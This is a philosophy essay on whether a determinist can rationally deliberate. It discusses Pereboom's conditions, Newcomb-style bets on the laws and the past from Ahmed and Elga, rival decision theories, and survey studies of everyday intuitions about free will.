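A proposition is settled for Mara, in Pereboom's sense, if she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it, whether or not the past and the laws of nature entail it.

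At five o'clock, Mara is not certain whether she will call. She takes it as given that she has a fever, that the practice closes at six and that determinism is true, and calling and not calling are both consistent with all of that. One of them is inconsistent with the complete truth about the past and the laws of nature, but she doesn't know that truth and so can't take it as given. She therefore meets the uncertainty condition. She would not meet it if her sister predicted the call and Mara trusted her sister's predictions completely.

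She meets the efficacy condition too. She believes that she would normally call if she judged it best to call, and would normally leave the phone in her bag if she judged that best. The man with two doors meets the uncertainty condition, since he doesn't know which door he will leave by. He fails the efficacy condition because he believes that one of the doors would stay shut even if he judged it best to leave by it.

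This contrast is central to Pereboom's reply. Mara thinks that one of her options is closed, but she does not think that it would stay closed whatever she concluded, the way the locked door would.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom still cannot explain the difference between cases where deliberating would be irrational and cases where deliberation-compatibilists think it appropriate. The efficacy condition is meant to explain this difference. Whether it succeeds depends on cases less straightforward than a locked door.

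### Sally and the predictor

In *Determinist deliberations*, Levy (2006) thinks deliberation-compatibilists must show that believing in determinism is consistent with deliberating and also that it does not put great psychological strain on people who deliberate. He thinks earlier examples had failed to show the second point. His own example adapts van Inwagen's example of the room. As Pećnjak and Anić report it, Sally is in a room with two doors, one locked and one unlocked, and she doesn't know which is which. She does know that the unlocked door is the one an alien scientist has predicted she will choose. He is never wrong, because he has complete knowledge of her nervous system and of the laws of nature.

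Levy concludes that Sally can and does deliberate, because she knows that which door she goes through depends on the outcome of her deliberation. Pećnjak and Anić reject this. They say she might as well choose a door without thinking, since whichever one she chooses will be unlocked. They also argue that nobody deliberates in a deterministic world, and so what happens in Sally's mind is not deliberation.

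If all Sally wants is to get out, they are right that she has no need to think, because she is guaranteed to get out by whichever door she picks. Suppose one door leads to the street and the other to the roof. She still can't pick a locked door, but she now has a reason to think before she picks. Mara has no guarantee like Sally's. If she does whatever comes into her head, she may leave the phone in her bag and be worse by morning.

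The two verdicts also answer different questions. Chevarie-Cossette distinguishes being irrational *to* deliberate from being irrational *in* deliberating, just as whether it is sensible to play Monopoly differs from whether someone is playing it well. In his example, an eccentric dean will give you a job if you deliberate about whether to accept a job that nobody has offered you. Deliberating is then useful, but something about the deliberation is still irrational. Sally may be in the opposite position. Levy argues that she can deliberate without inconsistent beliefs or strain, which could be true even if deliberating were a waste of her time.

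Levy's verdict has another weakness. The scientist has already unlocked one door, and if Sally had chosen the other, either he would have predicted that and unlocked it instead or she would have found it locked. Lewis and Dorr, in their different ways, hold the large-scale past fixed until shortly before a choice, which suggests that she would have found it locked. On that view, Sally is closer to van Inwagen's man than Levy allows, and it is doubtful that she meets Pereboom's efficacy condition. But deliberation-compatibilists do not have to defend her case, because most choices involve no lock set in advance to match a prediction. Nothing would have stopped Mara from leaving the phone alone if she had thought it best.

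### Betty's buttons

Cohen (2018), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, describes someone who meets Pereboom's conditions but, he argues, cannot rationally deliberate. Betty has to press one of two buttons. The left one gives her $1,000, which would help with her debts, and the right one gives $1,000 to the charity Oxfam, which she believes would help people far worse off than she is. She also believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will use a kind of radio control to make her slightly more or less selfish, and she will decide accordingly. They will not affect her judgment about which button she has most reason to press. She doesn't know how the coin landed.

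Betty is uncertain which button she will press. She also meets Pereboom's efficacy condition, which requires only a belief about what she would do "under normal conditions". The condition needs this qualification to allow for weakness of will. In Cohen's example, Brian is supervising a children's party and thinks he ought to help a friend move furniture that evening, but suspects he will feel too selfish by then. He can still deliberate about whether to help. Similarly, Betty can believe that she would normally press whichever button she judged best, while thinking that today isn't normal.

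Cohen's argument that Betty can't rationally deliberate relies on a principle he calls Causal Influence. Suppose you believe that someone else will do one of two things and that you can't causally contribute to either. You also believe that one of them is sufficient, given the laws, for a certain event, and that the other is sufficient for the event not to happen. According to the principle, you then can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit that event. For example, Alex is at home watching billiards on television. If the player strikes to the left, the 14 ball will go in, and if to the right, the 7 ball will. It would be absurd for Alex to deliberate about which ball to allow in. Betty believes that she can't affect the neuroscientists' decision and that their decision is sufficient for what she presses, so the principle implies that she can't rationally deliberate either.

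Cohen then moves the source of control further away, as Pereboom did with Plum. In his second case, Betty believes that neuroscientists programmed her at the start of her life. In the third, she believes that her community's training determined how she reasons, and in the fourth, only that ordinary determinism is true. Cohen finds no relevant difference between one case and the next, so he concludes that an ordinary determinist can't rationally deliberate. His deeper explanation is that people can't rationally deliberate while believing that they aren't the source of their acts, in a sense of "source" that determinism rules out.

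Caruso replies that Betty can rationally deliberate in all four cases. Alex is not involved in what happens on the billiard table, whereas Betty's press results from her decision, and its causes run through her psychology. According to Caruso, rational deliberation requires no other kind of influence. Cohen had foreseen that someone might exempt the agent's own decisions from his principle. He called the exemption ad hoc, admitted that his opponents would disagree, and left the matter as a stalemate. Caruso doesn't find it ad hoc, and he seems to be right. The principle's support comes from the case of a man who can't affect what he is watching, so it is reasonable to confine it to such cases.

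Caruso also distinguishes ultimate sources from sources in a weak sense, whose acts need only be caused by their own decisions. He agrees with Pereboom that people need to be ultimate sources to deserve blame or praise, but thinks that deliberators need only take themselves to be sources in the weak sense. So he can reject Cohen's argument about Betty and accept Pereboom's about Plum, although Cohen thinks that either both arguments succeed or both fail.

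Caruso's defence is less convincing for Betty's first case than for the others. Cohen says that Betty will press the button the coin selected, whichever button she judges best. Her decision causes the press, but she knows that her conclusion about what she ought to do makes no difference to which button she presses. It would be natural for her to stop trying to reach a good conclusion. An ordinary determinist like Mara has no such belief about her own conclusions. She thinks that if she had judged it best not to call, she probably wouldn't have called.

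A deliberation-compatibilist can therefore concede the first case and nothing more. Cohen objects that replies of this kind make too much of the neuroscientists' intentions. It would be strange, he says, if Betty could deliberate after learning that they were unconscious zombies. But the difference between Betty and Mara has nothing to do with intentions. Betty would be in the same position if she expected a natural disturbance in her brain to fix what she pressed, whatever she judged. The first case does show that "under normal conditions" is too permissive. The efficacy condition should exclude people who believe that their judgment will make no difference this time, but still admit Brian, who only suspects that he may not act on his.

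Cohen also sets a demanding standard for rational deliberation. He assumes that determinism is incompatible with the ability to do otherwise, and he counts deliberators as rational only if they have no false belief on that question. By this standard, a determinist who mistakenly accepts compatibilism does not deliberate rationally, however coherent her beliefs are. Cohen adds that if determinism turned out to be true, we would go on weighing our reasons, and that this would be no cause for despair.

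### When the reasons are equal

All these replies rely on what would happen if the deliberator judged one option to be best. Edmund Henden, whom Pećnjak and Anić quote, raises the case in which she judges neither to be best. They say that van Inwagen also thinks the clearest examples of deliberation are those in which the reasons on each side are equally good and the deliberator has to add something to select one.

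Suppose Mara has decided to call, and two doctors at the practice are equally good, kind and likely to be free. She has weighed everything and still has to pick one. Henden argues that deliberating further has a point only if she thinks it settles which doctor she picks. Since her reasons do not settle it, she must assume that her own extra effort to choose makes the difference. But if she believes the outcome depends solely on earlier states and events, the effort will seem pointless to her. So a determinist can't consistently engage in this kind of deliberation.

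The argument shows that Pereboom's efficacy condition does not cover people who judge neither option best. Chevarie-Cossette suggests replacing "judged it to be best" with "chose it". Mara can believe that, whichever doctor she chose, she would ask for that one.

Henden also requires that Mara's effort make the difference. A determinist can accept this, because an effort that has causes can still settle the matter. Without it, Mara might have dithered until six. If Henden means that nothing earlier may determine the effort, he is asking for an ultimate source, and it is not clear why someone choosing between two equally good doctors has to believe that she is one. He has defended a different claim, that people who think they are not ultimate sources would see no point in a certain kind of effort. That is partly a claim about motivation, which may differ between people.

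### Deciding to do what one may be unable to do

Choosing between equal options shows that deliberation has to end in a decision as well as a judgment, and Chevarie-Cossette builds his argument on this. It would be odd to announce, "I shall swim this afternoon, though I can't." Decisions help us plan, and nobody can base a plan on something they believe to be impossible. He concludes that we can't rationally decide to do something we believe we cannot do. He thinks it is nearly as bad to decide on one of two acts while believing that one of them is impossible and not knowing which.

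In his example, Skye believes that she lacks alternatives and is deciding between a run and a swim. Suppose she decides to run. She then expects to run and infers that she can, so her beliefs soon fit her decision. But for a moment she has decided on something that, as far as she knows, may be impossible for her. This can last longer if she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but spends a week suspecting that she won't go, because she must then also suspect that she can't. Someone who believes in alternatives can have the same doubts about whether she will go and still be sure that she can.

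Skye could answer that, to deliberate, she needs only to believe that she would go if she decided to and stuck to her decision. Chevarie-Cossette replies that she would then be adopting a conditional account of "can". On that account, people often can do what they don't do, so Skye was wrong to think she lacked alternatives. He thinks it ad hoc to use one sense of "can" for deliberating and another for free will.

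But incompatibilists have long had a reason to distinguish the two. Lehrer's man with the candy would take a red one if he chose to, and most philosophers agree that this is not enough to make him able to take it. Skye can say that she needs the conditional for planning, because she has to know what her decisions will lead to, and that free will requires more. The announcement about swimming sounds absurd because we take "I can't" to mean that something would make the attempt fail, and Skye doesn't believe that about her visit. If she suspects that she won't go, she has the same reason as anyone else to buy the train ticket now, because having it would make her more likely to go.

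## Choosing when the past and the laws settle the choice

Someone who believes in determinism may be able to deliberate without contradicting herself, but she still has to compare her options by supposing that she takes each one and asking what would happen. She has to hold much of the world fixed when she does this. Mara can't work out whether to call her doctor by imagining a call in a world where she never had a fever. The natural rule is to hold fixed whatever she can't influence, which seems to include the remote past and the laws of nature. In a deterministic world, though, only one option is consistent with both, so if she follows the rule strictly, she has nothing to compare that option with.

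The philosopher Arif Ahmed designed a series of bets that raise this difficulty for decision theory, the study of how people should rank their options. Causal decision theory, which many philosophers regard as the best theory available, seems to recommend choices in these bets that are certain to lose money.

### One box or two

Causal decision theory became popular because of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

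Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that you take them. Kment applies it to Newcomb's problem in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box.

Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would bring about, and nothing you do now can put money in the box or take it out. If q is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so you should take both, whatever q is. You also know that you would take both if you could see inside, whatever you saw.

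The two theories disagree about what it is to suppose that you do something. Evidential decision theorists treat it like learning that you do it, and causal decision theorists treat it like making it happen. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco gives the example of a Rolex. Learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. The difference seldom matters. For example, Mara already knows her temperature, so calling her doctor gives her no new evidence about how ill she is, and on either theory the value of the call depends on how much it is likely to help.

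### A bet on the distant past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P. Suzie is certain of determinism and also thinks she is free to take either bet. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2. The payoffs are as follows.

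| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't influence the state of the world in 10 million BC, or what the actual laws are. So a causal decision theorist gives P the same probability, p, whichever bet she supposes that Suzie takes:

- Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1.
- Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of p. But since Suzie is certain of determinism, she knows that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. So she knows before she chooses that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2. Kment observes that taking Bet 1 is much like betting that you are not making that very bet.

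The $9 comes entirely from the two outcomes in the table that cannot occur, winning $10 and losing $10. They enter the calculation because most causal decision theorists use Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. If P is true, Suzie takes Bet 2. On Lewis's theory, had she taken Bet 1 instead, a small miracle would have happened just beforehand and the distant past would have been the same. P would still have been true, and she would have won $10. Ahmed shows that, across the possibilities a causal decision theorist considers, Bet 1 wins exactly when something breaks the actual laws. So by taking Bet 1, Suzie would risk $1 to win $10 if the laws are broken, while certain that they won't be.

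A causal decision theorist might reply that this is nothing new. If Newcomb's predictor were infallible, people who took both boxes would be certain to leave with less than those who took one, and many causal decision theorists accept that. But Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the bets on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory doesn't really recommend Bet 1. The survey was informal, but several of the theory's later defenders also judge Bet 2 to be better. Ahmed adds that plenty of sensible people believe in determinism, whereas only someone with very odd beliefs thinks an infallible predictor has filled a box for them.

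It would also help the causal decision theorist if Suzie's choice caused the past state that determined it. On one theory of causation, a cause is whatever a free agent could use to influence something else, and that past state would then depend on what Suzie does. Ahmed objects that every human act would then cause all the past events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this result is about causation. He has no further argument against anyone who accepts the result.

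He also has a version for people who think the laws leave some things to chance. Suppose Suzie's choice matches the past state only 80 per cent of the time, and the payoffs are $3 and −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 and −$3 for Bet 2. Bet 1 is still better by $2 whether or not the proposition is true, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. This version is less damaging because people now sometimes win the $3 prize, so a causal decision theorist can treat the case as an ordinary Newcomb problem with a mediocre predictor.

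### Why the past and the laws can't both stay fixed

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that replacing Lewis's miracles with a better account of what would have happened can't be enough to escape the problem. He uses two cases in which you either raise your hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are exceptionless laws of nature. You think D is more likely true than false, and you know your choice has no influence over it.

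In "Betting on the laws", you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

In "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You would very much like H to be true, and you slightly prefer to keep your hand down. You can do nothing about 1900, and you will be a little better off with your hand down whether or not H is true. So anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for causal reasons should keep their hand down.

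Elga's proof covers every theory that values an option by averaging over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability on the supposition that you take the option. He calls these theories suppositional. Evidential decision theory is one, and so are the best-known versions of causal decision theory. The proof assumes only that, when you suppose that you do something, you treat it as certain and your probabilities still add up to 1. They can then be written like this:

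| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the meaning of H. If D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 together with D entailed that you would, so H is true. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H is false.

1. In "Betting on the laws", you are right to raise your hand if D is true, which has probability a. You are right to keep it down if D is false, which has probability d + f. Raising it is the better choice only if a is greater than d + f, so a must be greater than d.
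2. In "Newcomb on the past", let the truth of H be worth M and keeping your hand down be worth T. Raising your hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth Md + T.
3. The causal argument for keeping your hand down doesn't depend on how large T is. So keeping it down must be the better choice even when T is tiny compared with M, and this requires that a + b be no greater than d. So a can't be greater than d.
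4. The bet on the laws requires a to be greater than d, and the bet on the past requires that it not be. No suppositional theory can recommend both choices.

Elga also proves a result that is closer to the Consequence Argument. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident of D, and you hold that confidence fixed whichever option you are considering. When you suppose you raise your hand, H must be at least 90 per cent likely, because D and your raised hand together guarantee it. When you suppose you keep it down, H can be at most 10 per cent likely. So you can't also hold fixed your confidence in H, although H is entirely about 1900. The same is true whenever you think D more likely than not.

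Van Inwagen argued that nobody is able to do otherwise if determinism is true. Elga's calculation, which doesn't use the notion of ability, shows that someone fairly confident of a particular deterministic theory cannot assign consistent probabilities when she considers each option while keeping her opinions about both the past and the laws. The usual versions of causal decision theory avoid the contradiction by letting either the laws or the past vary.

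Lewis's counterfactuals let the laws vary, which gives causal decision theory a strange consequence for science. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) imagine that you are finishing a paper with overwhelming evidence for a deterministic theory L, and have only to endorse or deny L in the last line. Suppose L is true. If you endorse it, you are right, but if you had denied it, there would have been a miracle and L would have been false, so you would still have been right. If you deny it, you are wrong, but if you had endorsed it, there would again have been a miracle and L would have been false, so you would still have been wrong. Endorsing L is therefore no better than denying it if L is true, and worse if L is false. So causal decision theory permits you to deny L, however strong your evidence for it.

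Dorr's counterfactuals hold the laws fixed and let the past differ very slightly, so they give the right answer about this paper, and about Suzie. But Williamson and Sandgren change the subject of the paper to whether the universe was ever in a certain state. If you had denied that it was, the past would have been different and you would have been right, so causal decision theory with Dorr's counterfactuals permits you to deny it despite the evidence. The paper has to be about an exact microscopic state, because Dorr lets nothing larger vary, and nobody writes such papers. Williamson and Sandgren reply that causal decision theorists can hardly object to far-fetched examples, since Newcomb's problem is one. That is fair, but a theory that goes wrong only about facts nobody can formulate has a less serious problem than one that goes wrong about Newton's laws.

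### Denying that Suzie has a decision to make

James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, responded that we shouldn't apply the theory to Suzie in the usual way. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) report his argument that whatever such a person does, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. Joyce still allowed that people in a deterministic world can make decisions. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella has to consider whether it will rain, but can ignore the hypothesis that it will rain and the laws also determine that she takes the umbrella. Suzie can't ignore such hypotheses, because her winnings depend on them. Joyce called deliberation in a case like hers "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". Elga reads him as making the narrower claim that cases like Suzie's are not genuine Newcomb problems,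 so the causal argument for Bet 1 does not apply to them.

This reply stops causal decision theorists from recommending Bet 1, but also from recommending Bet 2. Sandgren and Williamson don't see why Suzie should stop being a decision-maker just because her payoff depends on what the laws determine. She doesn't know which bet she will take, and she can treat both as open, as Mara treats calling and not calling.

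Kment has a case that makes the problem clearer. You are almost certain of determinism, and you have to bet for it or against it. If you bet for it, you win $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If you bet against it, you lose $1,000,000 if it is true and win $1 if it is false. Suppose you reason, as Joyce does, that you would have no real choice if determinism were true, so you should consider only what happens if it is false. You will then bet against determinism, accepting an almost certain loss of $1,000,000 for a small chance of winning $1. Joyce didn't discuss this case, and perhaps he could treat it differently, but it is hard to see how his reply to Ahmed would allow him to.

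### Ignoring what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson want to keep Suzie's choice within decision theory and change how we evaluate it. One of their objections to Joyce's reply uses a case in which you choose among three acts. You know that one of three hypotheses is true and that each rules out a different act. The first act pays $100 if the hypothesis that rules it out is true, and nothing otherwise, so nobody could ever collect the $100. The other two acts each pay $10 whenever you are able to do them. Whichever hypothesis is true, you can still do two of the acts, so even someone who agrees with Joyce should admit that you have a decision to make. But it would be absurd to choose the first act because of the $100.

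They propose that if you are certain that an outcome would require a violation of the laws, you should give it no weight. You then divide the probability among the remaining outcomes and apply causal decision theory as usual. Suzie can ignore the outcomes in which she wins $10 on Bet 1 or loses $10 on Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In Newcomb's problem, the proposal excludes no outcomes, so you still take both boxes.

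Sandgren and Williamson's response is a natural one for a compatibilist. Suppose that P is true. Lewis would say that Suzie was able to take Bet 1, and that if she had, a miracle would have happened first. Sandgren and Williamson grant this, but add that its truth gives her no reason to take Bet 1, because acting in the hope of different laws is wishful thinking. They deny that this is evidential decision theory in disguise. On their view, Suzie ignores the $10 because the laws rule out her winning it, not because taking Bet 1 is bad news.

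Sandgren and Williamson leave open what to do if you are only 99 per cent sure that an outcome would break a law. Kment raises another problem. Somebody tossed a coin yesterday that lands heads four times in ten. You are certain of determinism, and P is now the proposition that the past and the laws determine that you keep your arm down. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, you win $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising your arm guarantees that P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. Keeping it down guarantees that P is true, so you win if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. But because of the coin, the laws allow you to win or lose whichever you do, so there is no outcome to ignore. Sandgren and Williamson's theory therefore gives the same values as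 ordinary causal decision theory. If p is your credence in P, raising your arm is worth 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down only 0.6p. They could presumably answer by treating a win through P and a win through the coin as different outcomes, but they define outcomes by what you care about, and you don't care how you win.

### Holding both fixed after all

Williamson and Sandgren acknowledge that ignoring unlawful outcomes does not solve the problem about endorsing L. To solve it, they suggest two further changes, and they think a causal decision theorist could accept either one.

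One option is to read the last line of the paper as a claim about the actual world. If L is true, then the actual world obeys L, and this would still be true of the actual world even if you had acted differently and something had broken L. So you do better to endorse L if it is true. The drawback is that a claim of this kind, if true, is necessarily true, and many theories of probability don't let us be 90 per cent confident of a necessary truth. Also, if someone insists on betting on L in the ordinary sense, Williamson and Sandgren have to say that this is not a coherent decision.

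Their other suggestion, which they take from Daniel Nolan, is to allow impossible worlds. In the nearest world where Mara puts her phone away, the past and the laws are exactly as they actually are, they jointly entail that she calls, and she doesn't call. No such world is possible, but we may still be able to reason about it sensibly if the impossibility stays local. Gallow also wants to hold the past and the laws fixed, and likewise proposes to change the theory of counterfactuals, not the theory of decision.

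This would affect the Consequence Argument, because Hausmann's proof of the repaired Beta assumes that whatever follows from things that would have been true would have been true as well. With impossible worlds, the past and the laws would each have been the same if Mara had put the phone away, yet it doesn't follow that she would have called. Williamson and Sandgren accept that, on their account, two things that would each have been true would not always have been true together. So a compatibilist who adopts it could grant that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws, even in the repaired sense, and still deny that Mara has no choice about calling. Slote wanted a position like this but did not manage to defend one. An incompatibilist can reply that if Mara puts her phone away only in impossible worlds, that is a good reason to think she can't do it. Williamson and Sandgren concede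 that impossible worlds may only help us to say what would happen if people did otherwise, without showing that people can do otherwise.

### Letting something differ between the two cases

Elga's proof assumes that you suppose an act in the same way in both of his cases and that your probabilities are the same in both. Two replies each reject one of these assumptions.

McNamara argues in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that what we hold fixed depends on the question that matters in the context. Suppose I offer you a bet on heads while a coin is in the air. You decline, and it lands heads. I can truly say that you would have won if you had accepted, so we hold fixed how the coin landed, even though it landed after you declined. We do so because the bet is about how the coin landed and your answer had no effect on that. Similarly, the question that matters in Newcomb's problem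 is how much money the opaque box contains, and in the bet on the laws it is whether L is true. If we hold the answers fixed, you should take both boxes and endorse L.

Suzie's case is harder because two questions fit it. If we ask whether P is true and hold the answer fixed, Bet 1 is better by $9. If we ask whether the laws hold, and they do, she wins with Bet 2 and loses with Bet 1. McNamara finds it clear that she should take the bet she will win, and tries to justify this by combining the two questions into a less detailed one. But the theory may then depend too heavily on how we describe a choice. Elga had thought an approach like this worth exploring, but warned that it isn't obvious what to hold fixed in choices that mix the two kinds of bet.

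Fusco allows your probabilities to change as you make up your mind. In her example, you live in Hoboken, and an excellent predictor has left you $10 there if she predicted that you would stay tonight, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. The more confident you become that you will stay, the more likely it is that the money is in Hoboken, and the better staying looks. The same is true of going. So what you should do depends partly on what you expect to do, and your expectation changes as you deliberate.

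Fusco treats the laws as a predictor. You begin both of Elga's cases with the same probabilities, but the prizes differ and can move those probabilities in different directions. In the bet on the laws, you can become increasingly confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that D predicted you would. In "Newcomb on the past", you become confident that you will keep it down. By the time you act, your probabilities differ between the two cases, and Elga's proof shows only that you could not make both choices with the same probabilities. If you faced both bets at once, you would add the prizes together, and you would no longer be in a Newcomb problem unless the small reward for keeping your hand down were greater than the prize for being right about D.

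This is a good answer to the proof as stated, but it concedes a lot. Elga's verdict was that you *should* endorse D in every such case, whereas Fusco argues only that you may come to do so. It also doesn't help Suzie, since Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of p. As she becomes sure she will take Bet 1, p falls towards zero and the values of the two bets approach −$1 and −$10. She will lose $1 and believe she has saved $9.

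### Mixing the two theories

Kment takes the rule that we should hold fixed what we can't influence more literally than other causal decision theorists. When you evaluate an option, you should ignore every world that differs from the actual one in any fact that your decision doesn't affect, including the laws. Under determinism, this would leave no worlds in which you take any option but your actual one. So he adds that you should evaluate each option *on the assumption* that it is compatible with those facts. If Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false and Suzie loses $1. If Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true and she wins $1.

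His theory agrees with evidential decision theory when you are certain that things beyond your influence determine your choice, and with causal decision theory when you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average of the values the two theories give it. This explains why the bet on the past seems different from the usual Newcomb problem. But it means that someone who is certain of determinism should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, which most causal decision theorists will find hard to accept.

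It also produces a sudden jump in the values of your options. Suppose you think it 50 per cent likely that the million is in the box. If you believe that the past and the laws give one of your options a 99.99 per cent chance but don't determine it, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you become certain that they do determine it, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that we should expect this, because your probability for the million, on the assumption that a given option is compatible with the past and the laws, also jumps at that point. This explains the jump but won't persuade anyone who thinks that a difference of one part in ten thousand can't matter so much.

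In another of Kment's cases, you have to assert or deny L, and you want to say something true. You know that one of these three hypotheses is correct:

- L is true, and with yesterday's state of the world it entails that you deny L (60 per cent).
- L is true, and with yesterday's state of the world it entails that you assert L (10 per cent).
- L is false, and the laws leave your choice to chance (30 per cent).

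To evaluate asserting L, Kment sets aside the hypothesis that rules out asserting it. This leaves 10 per cent for L and 30 per cent against, so you have a one in four chance of being right. To evaluate denying L, he sets aside the hypothesis that rules out denying it. This leaves 60 per cent for L and 30 per cent against, so you have a one in three chance of being right. You should therefore deny L, though you are 70 per cent confident that it is true. Kment thinks this is plausible on reflection. But the original complaint about causal decision theory was that it can favour betting against a law you believe in, and here Kment's theory requires you to do so.

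Ahmed's own answer is to give up causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, Suzie takes Bet 2, because she is certain to lose if she takes Bet 1 and certain to win if she takes Bet 2. You also endorse D, and you raise your hand in "Newcomb on the past" if you care enough about H. These choices can be justified without miracles, impossible worlds or shifts of context. Ahmed compares the causal decision theorist's mistake to betting on the tennis player Roger Federer because he will win 95 per cent of his future matches against Rafael Nadal, even though you know that this match is on clay and that Nadal will win all their future matches on clay. Causal decision theorists judge Bet 1 by how it does across a range of nearby worlds, though Suzie knows how it will do in the actual world.

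Evidential decision theorists must accept one-boxing, whether or not they are determinists. If the predictor is reliable enough, they will always leave the $1,000 behind, knowing that taking it would cost them nothing. Some people find this as absurd as taking Bet 1, and Elga, after setting out the alternatives, says he wishes he did not have to choose among them.

### What deliberation does for Suzie

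None of these theories supports the claim that deliberation is idle. They all rank options, which is worth doing only if people can act on the ranking. Ahmed argues that a decision theory must apply to the decisions people face, whether or not those decisions are free in the incompatibilist's sense. So even someone who accepts the Consequence Argument needs a theory of how to choose. Joyce's view comes closest to making deliberation pointless, but only where the prizes depend on what the past and the laws determine.

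Suppose Suzie follows causal decision theory and takes Bet 1. Had she been persuaded by evidential decision theory instead, she would have taken Bet 2. Lewis and Dorr can both accept this, but they disagree about what her payoff would have been. On Lewis's view, the distant past would have been the same, so P would still have been false and she would have lost $10. On Dorr's view, the past would have been very slightly different, P would have been true, and she would have won $1. Either way, her reasoning made a difference to which bet she took. Mara's position is simpler because the value of her call does not depend on any proposition like P. On all of these theories, she has good reason to weigh her rising temperature against her dislike of making a fuss.

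## What people take determinism to imply about deliberation

Philosophers widely agree that determinism would not stop Mara's thinking from affecting what she does, but other people may not agree. Experimental philosophers, who study philosophical intuitions with surveys and psychological methods, have described deterministic worlds to people with little or no philosophical training and asked what life there would be like.

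Whether the step from "settled" to "idle" is valid depends on what would happen without the deliberation, not on what people think would happen. But people's answers may help explain why the step feels compelling, and what they mean by words such as "decide" and "up to me". The answers also matter to incompatibilists, who often claim to have common sense on their side. Robert Kane, for example, wrote that most ordinary people "start out as natural incompatibilists" and that it takes clever philosophers to talk them out of it.

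### A robbery, a necklace and a wallet

In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues tested Kane's claim on students at Florida State University who had never taken a college philosophy course. They avoided the word "determinism" because in earlier surveys most people either did not know it or took it to mean roughly the opposite of free will. Instead, they described three deterministic worlds and told the students to assume that the descriptions were accurate.

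In one story, a supercomputer is given all the laws of nature and the current state of everything. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time in 2195, and he does. Of the students who read this, 76 per cent judged that he robbed the bank of his own free will. Among students who read other versions, 68 per cent judged that he freely saved a child and 79 per cent that he freely went jogging. When asked about responsibility, 83 per cent blamed him for the robbery and 88 per cent praised him for the rescue.

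Another story describes a universe that begins over and over from the same conditions, with the same laws. Each time, Jill decides to steal a necklace. 
In this case, 66 per cent thought she decided freely and 77 per cent held her responsible. In the last story, genes and upbringing completely cause people's beliefs and values. Fred and Barney are identical twins, one raised by a selfish family and the other by a kind one. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps his and Barney returns his, and 76 per cent judged that both acted freely. Smaller majorities blamed Fred (60 per cent) and praised Barney (64 per cent).

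These results count against the idea that most people see an obvious conflict between determinism and free will. They don't show what the students thought about deliberation, because nobody asked them. In the story of the twins, each man acts "after deliberation" and because of what he values. Nahmias and colleagues avoided suggesting that conscious deliberation does nothing, because people might then deny free will for a reason unrelated to determinism. But some readers may still draw that conclusion on their own.

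### Decisions that "have no effect"

In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got very different answers with another story. In their Universe A, everything is "completely caused by whatever happened before it", including John's decision to have French fries at lunch, so his decision "had to happen". Universe B is the same except that nothing completely causes human decisions. When asked whether people in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86 per cent of participants said no. But when other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and murders his wife and family to be with his secretary, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible.

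Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray (2011) suspected that the denials came from a misunderstanding. In *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, they offered an error theory, an explanation of why people might have a mistaken intuition. On their theory, people who read about a world like Universe A infer that its inhabitants' thoughts are bypassed, so that they would do the same things whatever they thought, wanted or tried. Bypassing would be an excellent reason to deny that the inhabitants have free will, but determinism does not imply bypassing.

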